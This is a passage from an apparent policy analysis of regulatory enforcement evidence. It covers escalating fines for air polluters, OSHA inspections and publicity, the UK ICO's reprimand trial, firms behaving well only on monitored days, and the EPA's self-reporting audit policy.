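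They then looked for the costs that best explained which plants invested and when. Suppose plants care only about fines, and they invest when doing so would save them $500,000 in expected fines but not when it would save $300,000. Investing must then cost between $300,000 and $500,000. Differences in enforcement across regions and industries help separate the burden of fines from that of inspections and of priority status itself.

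The working paper Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) estimates that investing was as costly to an average plant as a $480,000 fine. It also estimates that each quarter as a high-priority violator was equivalent to a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines and inspections, which may reflect damage to the plant's reputation. In a version of the model where costs vary, investing was equivalent to a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000 for 96 percent of plants.

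The economists used these costs to calculate how plants would respond to other systems of fines. If regular and high-priority violators paid the same fines and regulators still collected the same total, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep pollution damage at its original level with equal fines, regulators would have to increase total fines by 519 percent.

The working paper has slightly different figures (167 and 533 percent) and shows why the effects are so large. When fines do not escalate, the share of plants in the highest category rises from 1.3 percent to 30 percent. Plants can leave that category only by investing, and many no longer have enough reason to invest.

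Holding total fines constant makes this worse, because the same amount is spread over many more violators. Dividing total fines by the number of violators suggests that the average fine per violator falls from roughly $6,000 to $900 a quarter. Nyborg and Telle's regulator with a fixed budget faces a similar problem, because its threat weakens as violations spread. Pollution would rise much less if the regulator could collect more in total, although the estimate of 519 percent suggests that it would need to collect a great deal more.

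Doubling the current fines for high-priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3 percent, from $1.51 million to $1.47 million per plant each quarter. The evidence therefore supports penalizing these violators more heavily than others, but gives little reason to keep raising their fines.

Higher fines would also prevent some violations that the current system tolerates. If every violator paid for all the extra damage it caused, the share of plants that were regular violators would fall by more than half and pollution damage would fall by 13 percent, but average fines would be about 180 times higher. The main advantage of escalation is that it achieves a given level of pollution with far fewer fines, which matters when fines are costly or politically difficult to impose.

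### How much depends on the model

The pollution estimate depends heavily on whether the model lets costs vary between plants. Ending escalation raises pollution damage by 167 percent when costs vary, but by only about 21 percent when all plants have the same costs. The version with varying costs fits the data better, because some plants invested repeatedly while others hardly ever did. The estimate for fines is less sensitive to this assumption. Even if all plants had the same costs, keeping pollution constant without escalation would require total fines more than four times as high.

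The calculations also remove the reputational harm and other disadvantages of being a high-priority violator, so they measure more than the effect of charging equal fines. They keep the inspection rules, under which violators face more visits, so they provide little evidence about the value of inspecting repeat violators more often, which is half of Harrington's scheme. Leisten and Vreugdenhil's study of Texas plants addresses that question more directly, but it also relies on a structural model.

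Most importantly for graduated enforcement, plants in the model decide only whether to correct a violation. Violations occur by chance, and compliant plants do not decide whether to prevent them. Blundell and colleagues modeled plants this way partly because investments by compliant plants did not seem to prevent later violations in their data. The model therefore cannot represent a plant that deliberately violates until an inspector catches it. It supports escalation as a way to get violations corrected, but it does not show how many extra violations a mild first step would cause.

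The model also assumes that plants correctly anticipate how regulators will treat them. Plants that underestimate later fines would respond less to escalation than the model implies. The data include only large investments, not small improvements such as better maintenance. If heavier fines also encourage those, the benefits of escalation would be larger than estimated.

### The watch list and the Florida reform

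Two studies of actual changes in enforcement avoid some of these assumptions. The EPA used to keep a monthly watch list of high-priority violators that had not resolved their violations promptly. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) estimates that going on the list reduced a plant's probability of violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that publishing the list, which began in late 2011, reduced it by 15 to 23 points.

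The EPA designed the list for its own use, so the initial fall probably came from what regulators did to listed plants rather than from publicity. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, examined whether the list pushed state agencies to act, since the EPA rarely used its formal powers against lax states. If the list did push them, plants may have complied because their regulator finally acted against them rather than to avoid a harsher step. The EPA abolished the list in 2014.

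Florida provides better evidence on that threat. In June 2012 the EPA reviewed the state's environmental agency and found its penalties for high-priority violators inadequate. The state agency then increased penalties and monitoring for those violators but changed little for other plants. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) compared Florida's factories with those in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina before and after the review.

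Violations fell by 31 percent among plants that had previously been high-priority violators and by 43 percent among plants that had violated the rules but never reached that status. The second result is more revealing, because enforcement against ordinary violators had not become noticeably stricter. These plants may have complied because high-priority status had become more expensive. Emissions also fell, although the reduction among former high-priority violators could have been due to chance.

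Blundell also found signs that plants with higher compliance costs improved more. Harrington's model can explain this, whereas a simple increase in fines would normally most affect plants that can comply cheaply. But he had to infer costs from indirect measures, such as whether the owner had factories in other states, and some of the differences were only weakly significant.

The study cannot show that plants were responding to regulators' use of their records. A single serious accident can also make a plant a high-priority violator, so higher penalties for that status deter first violations as well as repeated ones. Blundell concludes that a clean test would vary the weight given to past violations while keeping the overall expected penalty constant, and no regulator has run one in this setting.

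Compliance in Florida improved within a year of the review, but the average fines that high-priority violators paid did not rise until 2014. Blundell attributes the delay to the time it takes to impose a penalty. Plants may have anticipated the higher fines or responded to the extra monitoring that began in 2013. The estimated increase in fines relative to the neighbouring states was also too uncertain to rule out chance. The reform as a whole seems to have worked, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

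### Severe violators in workplace safety

Heavier inspection of repeat violators is a threat only if the regulator has the staff to carry it out. An earlier OSHA programme used such broad criteria that the agency could not keep up with the follow-up inspections. OSHA therefore narrowed the criteria in 2010, when it set up the Severe Violator Enforcement Program for employers with wilful, repeated or uncorrected violations involving serious dangers.

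OSHA's *Severe Violator Enforcement Program White Paper* (2013) reviews the first 191 cases. By February 2012, inspectors had completed follow-up visits in 39 of them. They had tried and given up in another 56 because the site had closed, the work had finished or the company had gone out of business. All but four of these cases were in construction, where many of the employers were small companies that moved from site to site.

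This is a practical version of Scholz's condition. A bad record matters little to a company that its regulator cannot find again. Enforcement based on past violations therefore suits a refinery, which stays in one place for decades, much better than a roofing firm that lasts for a few contracts. A regulator can improve its chances of finding a violator again by attaching the record to the owners as well as the company, or by requiring the company to report where it will work next. OSHA included this reporting requirement in some settlements.

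Appeals caused further delay because OSHA could not make a follow-up visit until the dispute ended. Employers contested 44 percent of severe-violator cases, compared with 8 percent of OSHA cases nationally. The national figure includes minor citations that few employers would contest, so the gap does not show that the programme caused more appeals. But employers have more reason to appeal when a violation also brings a damaging status, as mine operators had under a similar rule for mines with a pattern of violations.

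None of the 18 follow-up inspections that OSHA completed by September 2011 led to a new severe-violator case. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample is small and excludes companies that inspectors could not find. The review also has no comparison group and does not report whether injuries fell, so it cannot show that the programme made workplaces safer. In 2022 the US Department of Labor widened the criteria again to cover all types of hazard, which makes staffing a more pressing concern.

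### The case against rising penalties

The economist Winand Emons argued in 2003 that penalties should fall with each offence if offenders have limited wealth. The state can then fine a second offence more heavily only by fining the first less, and it catches fewer people twice than once.

Suppose a firm with assets of 100 has two opportunities to violate and a 20 percent chance of detection each time. If it violates both times, the regulator has a 36 percent chance of catching it at least once but only a 4 percent chance of catching it twice. A fine of 100 for the first detection and nothing for the second costs the firm 36 on average. Two fines of 50 cost it 20. A warning followed by a fine of 100 costs it only 4, so the warning removes almost all of the deterrent effect.

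This argument applies when the offender's wealth limits the total it can be fined, as with a small company that one large fine would bankrupt. For a large company, the limit is usually the statutory cap on the fine for each violation. A low first fine then doesn't make a larger second fine possible, and the regulator could impose the maximum every time, so escalation needs some other justification.

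One justification is that some violations are accidents. Blundell and colleagues give the simple example of a plant whose equipment fails by chance. Fining the plant immediately does not undo the failure or give it any further reason to make repairs. If the regulator instead announces that it will fine only plants that fail to invest in repairs, a plant that can afford repairs will make them and pay no fine. Emons himself later showed that rising penalties can be best when law-abiding people may also offend by accident and the gains from offending are large.

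Escalation also helps when the regulator does not know how much compliance would cost each firm. Firms that can fix their violations cheaply do so while fines are still low, and those facing higher costs hold out until the fines rise. The regulator therefore reserves its heaviest penalties for the firms that need them, without working out in advance which firms those are.

The case for reserving heavier penalties for repeat violators is strongest when a firm can correct the violation and little harm occurs in the meantime. It is much weaker when a firm breaks a rule deliberately or causes irreversible harm. A firm that plans to violate only once never faces the higher penalty, and a fine imposed after irreversible harm cannot prompt the firm to undo it.

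## What fines and publicity add to an inspection

A regulator that inspects and advises but never fines probably gives up much of what enforcement can achieve. In Pennsylvania, injuries fell by 19 to 24 percent annually after inspections that brought a penalty, and researchers found no such effect after inspections without one. A single fine at an American paper mill cut violations across the state's mills by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly at other mills. Press releases about dangerous workplaces improved compliance at others nearby. But fined firms differ from other firms, and none of these studies compared otherwise identical inspections with and without a fine.

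### Inspections with and without penalties

The Californian study by Levine and two colleagues, which found 9.4 percent fewer injuries at randomly inspected firms, is good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 18 percent. The researchers also did not know which firms had been in the random draw, so they compared the inspected firms with others in the same industry and region that had gone at least two years without an inspection. For this reason, a US Labor Department review rated the study's causal evidence as moderate.

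The Californian average combines inspections that ended in a fine with those that did not. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) separated the two in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*. They linked injury claims to employment records for single-site Pennsylvania manufacturers with more than ten employees from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year over the next two years. Inspections without penalties had no such effect, and neither did inspections of workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

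These results are compatible with California's. If half of all inspections brought a penalty and led to a reduction of 19 to 24 percent, and the other half had no effect, the average reduction would be about 10 to 12 percent.

The fines may not have caused the fall in injuries, because inspectors fine firms where they find violations. Suppose an inspector visits 100 workplaces. At 50 of them, an unguarded machine causes two of the ten injuries each year, and the other 50 have no violations. The inspector fines the first 50 and orders them to fit guards. Their injuries fall by 20 percent while injuries at the others stay the same, as in Pennsylvania. But the guards prevented the injuries, and the firms might have fitted them without a fine. Fined firms may also be more likely to have just had an unusually bad year, so their injuries could have fallen anyway.

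To isolate the effect of fines, an agency would have to find similar violations at two groups of firms, order both groups to correct them, and waive the fine for one group chosen at random. Agencies dislike doing this because it means treating similar offenders differently.

A fine may also work by getting managers' attention. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) contrast the usual model, in which a firm weighs the costs and benefits of compliance, with one in which managers deal with problems one after another and an inspection makes them think about safety. In the second model, even a small fine could matter if it gets the inspector's report to a senior manager. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, found that some inspections prompted safety measures that went beyond the legal standards, which is hard to explain as a calculated attempt to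 avoid the next fine.

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) covers 43 studies, selected from 11,947 publications after a search of 13 databases. According to AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, the review found that inspections that end in citations or penalties reduce injuries. The evidence on inspections without penalties was weaker and pointed to no effect. But studies that compare fined with unfined firms can all share the bias in the example above, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. In another review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues wrote that better evaluations, such as randomised trials, were urgently needed.

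### Where the workplace studies conflict

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above and just below a cutoff for OSHA inspections, rather than fined and unfined firms. OSHA put workplaces on its main inspection list if their injury rate exceeded the cutoff, which was, for example, 15 cases per 100 full-time workers. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is much like one with a rate of 14.9, but OSHA was far more likely to inspect the first. Any sudden difference in later injuries at the cutoff should therefore be due to enforcement.

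The data cover 154,808 pairs of observations, four years apart, from 61,702 workplaces. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 23 percentage points, of a citation by 18 and of a penalty by 15. An inspection reduced the rate of injuries that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20 percent in the next calendar year. The published version, Li and Singleton (2019), reports no effect in later years. Because citations and penalties rose at the same cutoff as inspections, the design cannot show which of the three reduced injuries. About two-thirds of the extra inspections brought a penalty, so the result doesn't show that inspection and advice are enough without penalties.

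As part of the programme, OSHA also wrote to every workplace above a lower cutoff that its injury rate was high compared with the national average. Workplaces just above that cutoff later had no fewer injuries than those just below it, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny improvement. OSHA did not allege a violation or ask for a particular correction in the letter, so it resembles Telle's letter to Norwegian importers more than the German notices about website faults.

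The federal lottery, part of the same programme, suggests a much smaller effect than 20 percent. Arnold Ventures estimates a 4 percent effect for the workplaces that OSHA inspected, without adjusting for unselected workplaces that also received a visit. The later *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years.

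Part of the remaining gap arises because the studies counted different injuries. The lottery study counted injuries that kept people off work. On that narrower measure, Li and Singleton found no clear effect either. Their 20 percent includes injured workers who stayed on the job with lighter duties, and they suggest that inspections may have made some of those injuries mild enough to need only medical treatment. Employers report these figures themselves, so some may also have recorded borderline cases differently after an inspection, although Li and Singleton found very few citations for false records.

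Differences over time are harder to explain. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2004) estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by 15 percent in the period that began in 1979, by 8 percent in 1987–91 and by a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff tested several explanations but could not account for the decline. The Pennsylvania estimate for the following years is higher than any of these. A regulator can't assume that a fine that worked in one decade or state will work as well in another.

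Large firms may be the least responsive to a visit alone. Haviland and colleagues found no effect above 250 employees, perhaps because these firms already had safety staff or because a typical fine was trivial to them. In Li and Singleton's data, an inspection raised the average penalty by only about $6,200. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills with larger owners responded less to inspections than other mills did, but more to other enforcement actions.

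### How one fine affects other firms

All these estimates cover only the inspected firm, so they understate what fines achieve if a fine also deters neighbouring firms. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this effect using the records of 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so the data showed violations whether or not an inspector had visited.

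Fines were rare. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills committed 423 violations and regulators imposed 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000. Only eight of the 23 state and federal authorities in the sample fined anyone for these discharges.

Shimshack and Ward found that fining one mill reduced the probability of a violation at mills across the state by about 64 percent in the first year. They allowed for lasting differences between states and mills, for the season and for trends over time. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27 percent, but that could be due to chance. The fined mill improved only slightly more than others in the state, and that difference could also be due to chance.

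Their explanation is that a fine changes the regulator's reputation. A mill does not know how its regulator will treat a violation, so it learns from what happens to other mills. It expects stricter treatment after seeing a neighbour pay a fine, and more lenient treatment after seeing violations go unpunished.

However, regulators impose fines after violations, and violations might have fallen from a peak without any fine. This is less likely to explain the whole result because a fine came more than five months after the violation on average, whereas an unusually bad spell at a mill had faded by the fourth month. A state that starts to fine may also have become stricter in ways the records would not show, such as in private meetings with mills. And the estimate depends on 24 fines, so a few more could change it a good deal.

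Shimshack and Ward also found no sign that mills hid their violations after a fine instead of reducing them. They compared months when an inspector was present with months when none was. Employees could go to prison for false reports, which gave them a strong reason to be truthful.

The regulators also took 44 formal steps that cost the mills nothing directly, such as administrative orders and notices of non-compliance. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these on the mills that received them or on their neighbours. This result fits poorly with the enforcement pyramid, which has such notices as its middle layers. In theory a notice should signal that a fine is coming, but in most of these states no mill was ever fined for a discharge.

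### Publicity as a sanction

A regulator's reputation spreads only if firms hear what it does. In 2009 OSHA began sending local media and trade publications a press release about any inspection that led to a fine of at least $40,000. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used that threshold to measure how publicity affected other workplaces.

Johnson compared how workplaces behaved when a neighbour's fine was just above the threshold with how they behaved when it was just below. The two fines are almost the same, so a difference in the neighbours' behaviour should be due to the press release issued for the higher fine. This requires that chance decides which side of the threshold a fine falls on, as Johnson (2014) explained in an early version of the study. If inspectors raised some fines to get publicity for the worst offenders, the comparison would be less reliable.

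After a press release, similar workplaces within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Violations fell by about 36 percent within ten kilometres and about 30 percent within fifty. Injuries also fell. In slides on the research, Johnson (2022) puts the improvement within fifty kilometres at three-quarters of what OSHA would have achieved by inspecting all of those workplaces.

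Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. He told Safety+Health (*"Regulation by Shaming"*, 2020) that the figure involved some assumptions. The calculation starts from about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles, so a press release would replace far fewer inspections in a region with few such workplaces.

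The evidence suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction more than their customers'. The effect of press releases was much larger where unions were strong, and larger where local newspapers were healthy. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that both have declined, so the same press release might achieve less today. Social media may partly make up for this, but Johnson calls that a question for future research.

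Every inspection in Johnson's comparison led to a fine of roughly $40,000, so his results show that publicity adds to the effect of a fine, but not whether it could replace one.

### Reprimands in place of fines

From June 2022 to June 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tried a policy of fining public bodies only in the most serious cases. It would otherwise rely mainly on published reprimands, which state how an organisation broke the law but impose no penalty. The Commissioner, John Edwards, argued in the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024) that fines punish the victims of a data breach twice, because the money comes out of the budget for public services.

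The ICO's *Post-implementation review* (2024) counts 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, up from 39 in the previous two years. The ICO fined public bodies four times, for a total of £1.2 million. It estimates that under its usual approach it might have fined them £23.2 million, partly because seven of the reprimands would have been fines. It used warnings and enforcement notices, which can order an organisation to make changes, less than it had planned.

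The ICO surveyed data protection officers in central government and the devolved administrations, and 20 of the 22 who answered thought reprimands were important for sharing good practice. Many said their senior managers feared the embarrassment of a reprimand. The Department for Work and Pensions changed its own procedures after reading about a breach at another public body, and other departments copied some of the changes.

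Several officers in local authorities and other public bodies, however, said that the weaker threat of fines had made it harder to get resources or keep managers interested in compliance. Some public bodies believed for a time that the ICO had stopped fining them, or even regulating them. Some outside critics thought the policy too lax, while others wanted the ICO to extend it to private companies.

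The split may reflect what each group received. The ICO reduced fines for all public bodies but offered extra advice and meetings with senior officials only to central government, so the dissatisfied group got only the lower fines. This fits the idea that publicity and contact can partly replace fines but leniency alone cannot. However, the groups also differ in their budgets and in how closely ministers watch them, and the evidence is opinions from small samples.

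The review does not show whether public bodies broke the law less often, because it had no comparison group and many of the cases that ended during the trial concerned earlier conduct. Eight of the 22 officers said greater contact with the ICO had improved compliance, and eight saw no change. The ICO's own economists wrote the review. They had not designed the trial, and they reported its failings openly, but an outside evaluator would have been more convincing.

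The reprimands also had a small audience. Those published between April 2023 and June 2024 had each received between 345 and 2,790 views on the ICO's website by the end of August 2024, and some may have come from journalists or ICO staff. OSHA, by contrast, sent its press releases to newspapers near the workplace.

The ICO still fined some bodies during the trial, and one official welcomed this because it kept the risk of a fine real. Another found it useful to know what the fine would have been, because a specific figure was easier to explain to colleagues than an abstract threat. A regulator that wants to avoid taking money from an organisation's budget could publish such a figure with every reprimand.

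In late 2024 Edwards decided to keep the approach but make its limits clearer. The ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) reserves fines for "the most egregious cases" and lists factors that could make a case egregious, including serious harm, intent or a high degree of negligence, and similar earlier breaches. Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach* quotes his argument that he has other ways to hold public bodies to account, such as going to senior officials or to Parliament. Private companies face much less pressure of that sort, and their owners bear the cost of a fine, so the case for sparing public bodies does not apply to them.

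### Do privacy fines deter other firms?

It is much less clear whether GDPR fines change the behaviour of firms that were not fined. The ICO's economists found little empirical work on data protection when they reviewed research on deterrence, so they relied mostly on other fields. They do mention early signs that the ICO's enforcement notices under freedom of information law influenced other public bodies. If that holds up, it would be an exception to the paper-mill result for orders without fines.

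The noyb campaign comes closest to showing what fines and publicity add for private firms. But the websites that improved without hearing from the group were reacting at most to a threat of complaints, because that threat had not led to any fines when the campaign began.

Researchers could adapt the paper-mill design to privacy by scanning websites every month, as several teams already do, and checking whether other firms in the same industry and country changed their websites after the national authority fined one of them. For small fines, firms in neighbouring countries could serve as a comparison group. The largest fines make news across Europe, so hardly any unaffected firms would be left to compare.

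### Size against certainty

Becker's condition gives equal weight to the size and the probability of a penalty. The evidence suggests that firms respond more to whether a regulator fines at all than to how large the fine is, at least where fines are rare.

The paper mills' 24 fines come to about $2,700 for each of the 423 violations (24 × $48,000 ÷ 423). A large mill would hardly notice that sum, so either compliance was cheap or mills feared something besides the fines. Shimshack and Ward mention bad publicity, a worse relationship with the regulator and heavier penalties for repeat violations.

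When fines are rare, a single one can also greatly change what firms expect. Suppose a mill believes that its regulator fines 2 percent of violations, and raises its estimate to 6 percent when a neighbour is fined. Its expected fine triples, whereas doubling the size of fines would only have doubled it. The effect should shrink as fines become routine, because firms then learn little from one more.

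Shimshack and Ward also repeated their analysis using the size of fines. A 1 percent increase in total fines reduced violations by 0.11 percent, so doubling the total would reduce them by about 7 percent, compared with 64 percent for imposing a fine at all. The estimate for size mostly reflects the contrast between years with some fines and years with none, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a regulator that already fines firms increases its fines.

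Stafford's study of hazardous waste and the model of air polluters suggest that larger penalties improve compliance modestly. Inspecting more often may not be a substitute if inspections rarely lead to penalties, which is one possible reason Telle's letter to Norwegian importers had no effect. None of these studies varied both the size and the probability of fines in the same industry, so the comparison is rough.

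There is some evidence against frequent sanctions too. The ICO's review cites a comparison of workplace safety in Britain, Germany and France between 2008 and 2014, which found no link between frequent sanctions and fewer fatal accidents. Careful targeting, engagement and prevention seemed to work better. The comparison covered only three countries, so differences in their industries or safety cultures could easily hide an effect of sanctions.

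The size of a fine matters more when breaking the rule is very profitable. A firm that gains $10 million from a violation will not stop for a $48,000 fine, even if the fine is certain. Fines should also increase with the severity of the violation. The review cites the economist George Stigler's argument that if minor assault and murder carry the same punishment, the law gives an attacker no reason to stop at assault. Likewise, a regulator that imposed the maximum fine for every late report would have no larger fine left to deter a firm from concealing the incident altogether.

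## Detection and self-reporting

A regulator cannot warn or fine a firm for a violation that nobody has noticed. New York State auditors checked 32 companies' compliance with New York City's law on hiring algorithms and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's own agency had found one. In India, doubling the inspections at a group of factories raised compliance only slightly, apparently because the extra visits went to plants chosen at random. Some regulators also reward firms that report their own violations. American facilities that did so went on to have 20 percent fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than similar facilities, but the improvement was clear only at those with clean records.

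Detection can fail if the regulator doesn't inspect a firm, doesn't recognise a violation, or doesn't later check that the firm has corrected it. Suppose an agency inspects a fifth of firms each year, its inspectors recognise half of the violations at those firms, and it checks half of the corrections that firms report. A violator then has a 10 percent chance of receiving a notice in any year, and only a 5 percent chance of receiving one that the agency follows up. A firm that knows this can falsely claim, as TicketNetwork did in Connecticut, that it has fixed the problem, and there is an even chance that the agency will not check.

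### Choosing whom to inspect

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where it was high despite strict limits. Working with the state's environmental regulator, they doubled the rate of inspection for one group of plants and left the others under the usual regime. The researchers required random assignment, so officials could not choose which plants received the extra inspections.

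Plants in the first group complied only slightly more than the others. The random visits also uncovered fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose. Duflo and colleagues therefore suspected that the extra inspections had gone to the wrong plants. They built a structural model to separate the effect of more inspections from that of removing officials' choice of which plants to visit.

They estimate that officials concentrated the inspections they assigned themselves on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten a year, while half of the plants received fewer than one. In the model, inspections that officials assign reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. If each further visit were as useful as the last, a regulator choosing plants at random would need about three times as many inspectors for the same reduction.

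The trial shows only that extra random inspections did little. The threefold advantage comes from the model, which assumes that officials send inspectors where they expect the largest reduction in pollution. Officials with that discretion can also spare firms they favour, perhaps in return for a bribe. A regulator might therefore keep a small share of its inspections random, which would make favouritism harder and show how common violations are among firms that nobody suspects.

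The officials' choices were valuable even though their information was poor, and Duflo and colleagues calculate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. AI regulators may have even less information at first. Inspectors can see a factory's chimney and check its past readings, but an employer that uses a biased hiring program looks much like one that doesn't. Until a regulator has some way to tell them apart, the inspections it chooses may do little better than random ones.

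### Behaving well on the day

Firms might also comply only when they expect to be checked. This is usually hard to measure because nobody records what they do the rest of the time. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to get around this problem for American air pollution. The EPA uses local monitors to decide whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. Many monitors run only every sixth day to save money, and the agency publishes the dates before the year begins. Zou measured the air around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013, including on days when the monitors were off.

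The satellite detected 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The monitoring schedule is the likely cause, because nothing else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle. There was also no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit.

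The gap between monitored and unmonitored days averaged only 1.6 percent, but it exceeded 7 percent when particle levels in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou also studied 490 sites where the monitor eventually closed. Pollution then rose on what had been monitoring days and changed little on the others, which shows that the monitored days had been artificially clean.

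It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA penalises counties rather than factories for missing the limits, and factories rarely see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them, and they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. But Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings alone probably cannot explain the cleaner air. Some factories may also have cut production for a day. The difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was larger in places with many wood-product makers, an industry that often runs below full capacity.

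More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that took readings every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance, although Zou found signs of the same behaviour at some of them. According to the EPA's 1993 figures, monitoring a site cost $41,000 a year if done daily and $21,000 if done every sixth day. Switching the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily monitoring would therefore have cost about $12 million more a year.

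Daily monitoring is less useful if the people being monitored control the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for signs that local agencies had switched them off strategically. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Most areas showed no such pattern, but a regulator that read only the official data would not have known which ones did.

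Cure periods create a similar opportunity because the firm knows when the regulator will check the correction. A company could switch off a tracker on day 59 and switch it on again on day 70. Regulators can guard against this by checking again months later without notice, as Maass and colleagues did with German websites. A model provider that can see the tests in an evaluation can also prepare for the next ones, so an EU rule lets the Commission make the provider switch off logging during the evaluation.

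### When it pays to report

A firm usually knows more about its own violations than any inspector does. The economists Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard theory of deterrence. A firm that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, reports a violation if:

s ≤ p × F

A firm will report its own violation if the reduced penalty for doing so is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the probability that the regulator would otherwise detect the violation. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a $5 million fine, the expected penalty for staying silent is $500,000, so the firm will report if the reduced penalty is that amount or less.

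If the regulator sets the reduced penalty at $500,000, deterrence doesn't weaken, because a firm that is thinking of breaking the rule expects to pay $500,000 whether it reports or not. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves the regulator the cost of finding the firms that report and spares those firms uncertainty about the penalty. If the regulator lowers the penalty much further, more firms report, but breaking the rule becomes cheaper.

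The condition leaves out the cost of correcting the violation. Suppose the correction costs $200,000 and a firm that stays silent pays for it only if caught. Silence then costs $520,000 on average (10 percent of $5.2 million), so the firm reports only if the reduced penalty is $320,000 or less. If the chance of detection is 1 percent, silence costs $52,000 on average, and the firm will not report even if the regulator waives the penalty. A regulator that encourages self-reporting therefore still needs inspections.

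Self-reporting also works badly alongside a guaranteed right to cure. A firm that stays silent already expects to pay no fine and can also postpone the correction, so the regulator has no discount to offer. A Texas company that discovers a violation of the state's AI law has no financial reason under that law to tell the attorney general.

### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA offers reduced penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Its Audit Policy dates from 1995, and the agency revised it in 2000. It works as follows:

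1. The company discovers a violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance. Violations that it finds through monitoring required by law do not qualify.
2. The company tells the EPA in writing within 21 days. As EHS Daily Advisor explains, the period starts when any officer, director, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation, so the company can't delay it by keeping the news from senior managers.
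3. The company corrects the violation and repairs any damage, in most cases within 60 days of discovering it. If it reported on the last permitted day, it has 39 days left.
4. The company takes steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperates with the EPA.
5. The EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the gravity of the violation, and generally does not recommend criminal prosecution. It can still recover what the company saved by complying late.

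A company cannot use the policy if the EPA or somebody else would probably have found the violation anyway. It is also ineligible if it had a similar violation within the past several years, or if the current violation caused serious harm or broke an existing order or settlement. A company that meets every condition except the requirement for an audit or compliance system receives a 75 percent reduction instead of a full waiver.

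Under the original policy, companies had only 10 days to report. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, and about half of those met all the other conditions. The EPA extended the deadline because the 10-day limit was excluding companies that had otherwise done what the agency wanted. The 21-day and 60-day limits still applied in 2025, according to *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025).

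The reduction gives companies that saved little by breaking the rule the strongest reason to report. Suppose a violation carries a gravity penalty of $100,000 and saved the company $30,000. The company pays $30,000 if it reports and meets every condition, and $130,000 if it stays silent and the EPA catches it. Leaving aside the cost of correction, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of detection is at least 23 percent. Without an audit system, the company would pay $55,000 after reporting, and the chance of detection would have to be at least 42 percent. But if a company that met every condition had saved only $1,000 by not filing a form, a 1 percent chance would be enough.

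We would therefore expect companies to report mostly paperwork violations, and they do. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they more often involved reporting failures and less often emissions. Companies may also find paperwork errors more easily than emissions violations, so the pattern does not prove that they hid the serious cases.

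Minor disclosures take little work to process. The EPA now has an online portal that automatically resolves some of them, mainly failures to report hazardous chemicals. According to National Law Review, a company that meets all nine conditions of the policy receives an electronic notice that it owes no civil penalty, provided that its disclosure is accurate and complete. The EPA checks only a sample of these disclosures. That is reasonable for a late form, but a company could exploit it if correcting the violation were expensive and outsiders couldn't see whether the company had done so.

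### Did the companies that reported improve?

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. In an early version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) followed 688 of them that were subject to the Clean Air Act. They compared each one with facilities in the same industry that had disclosed nothing but had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years.

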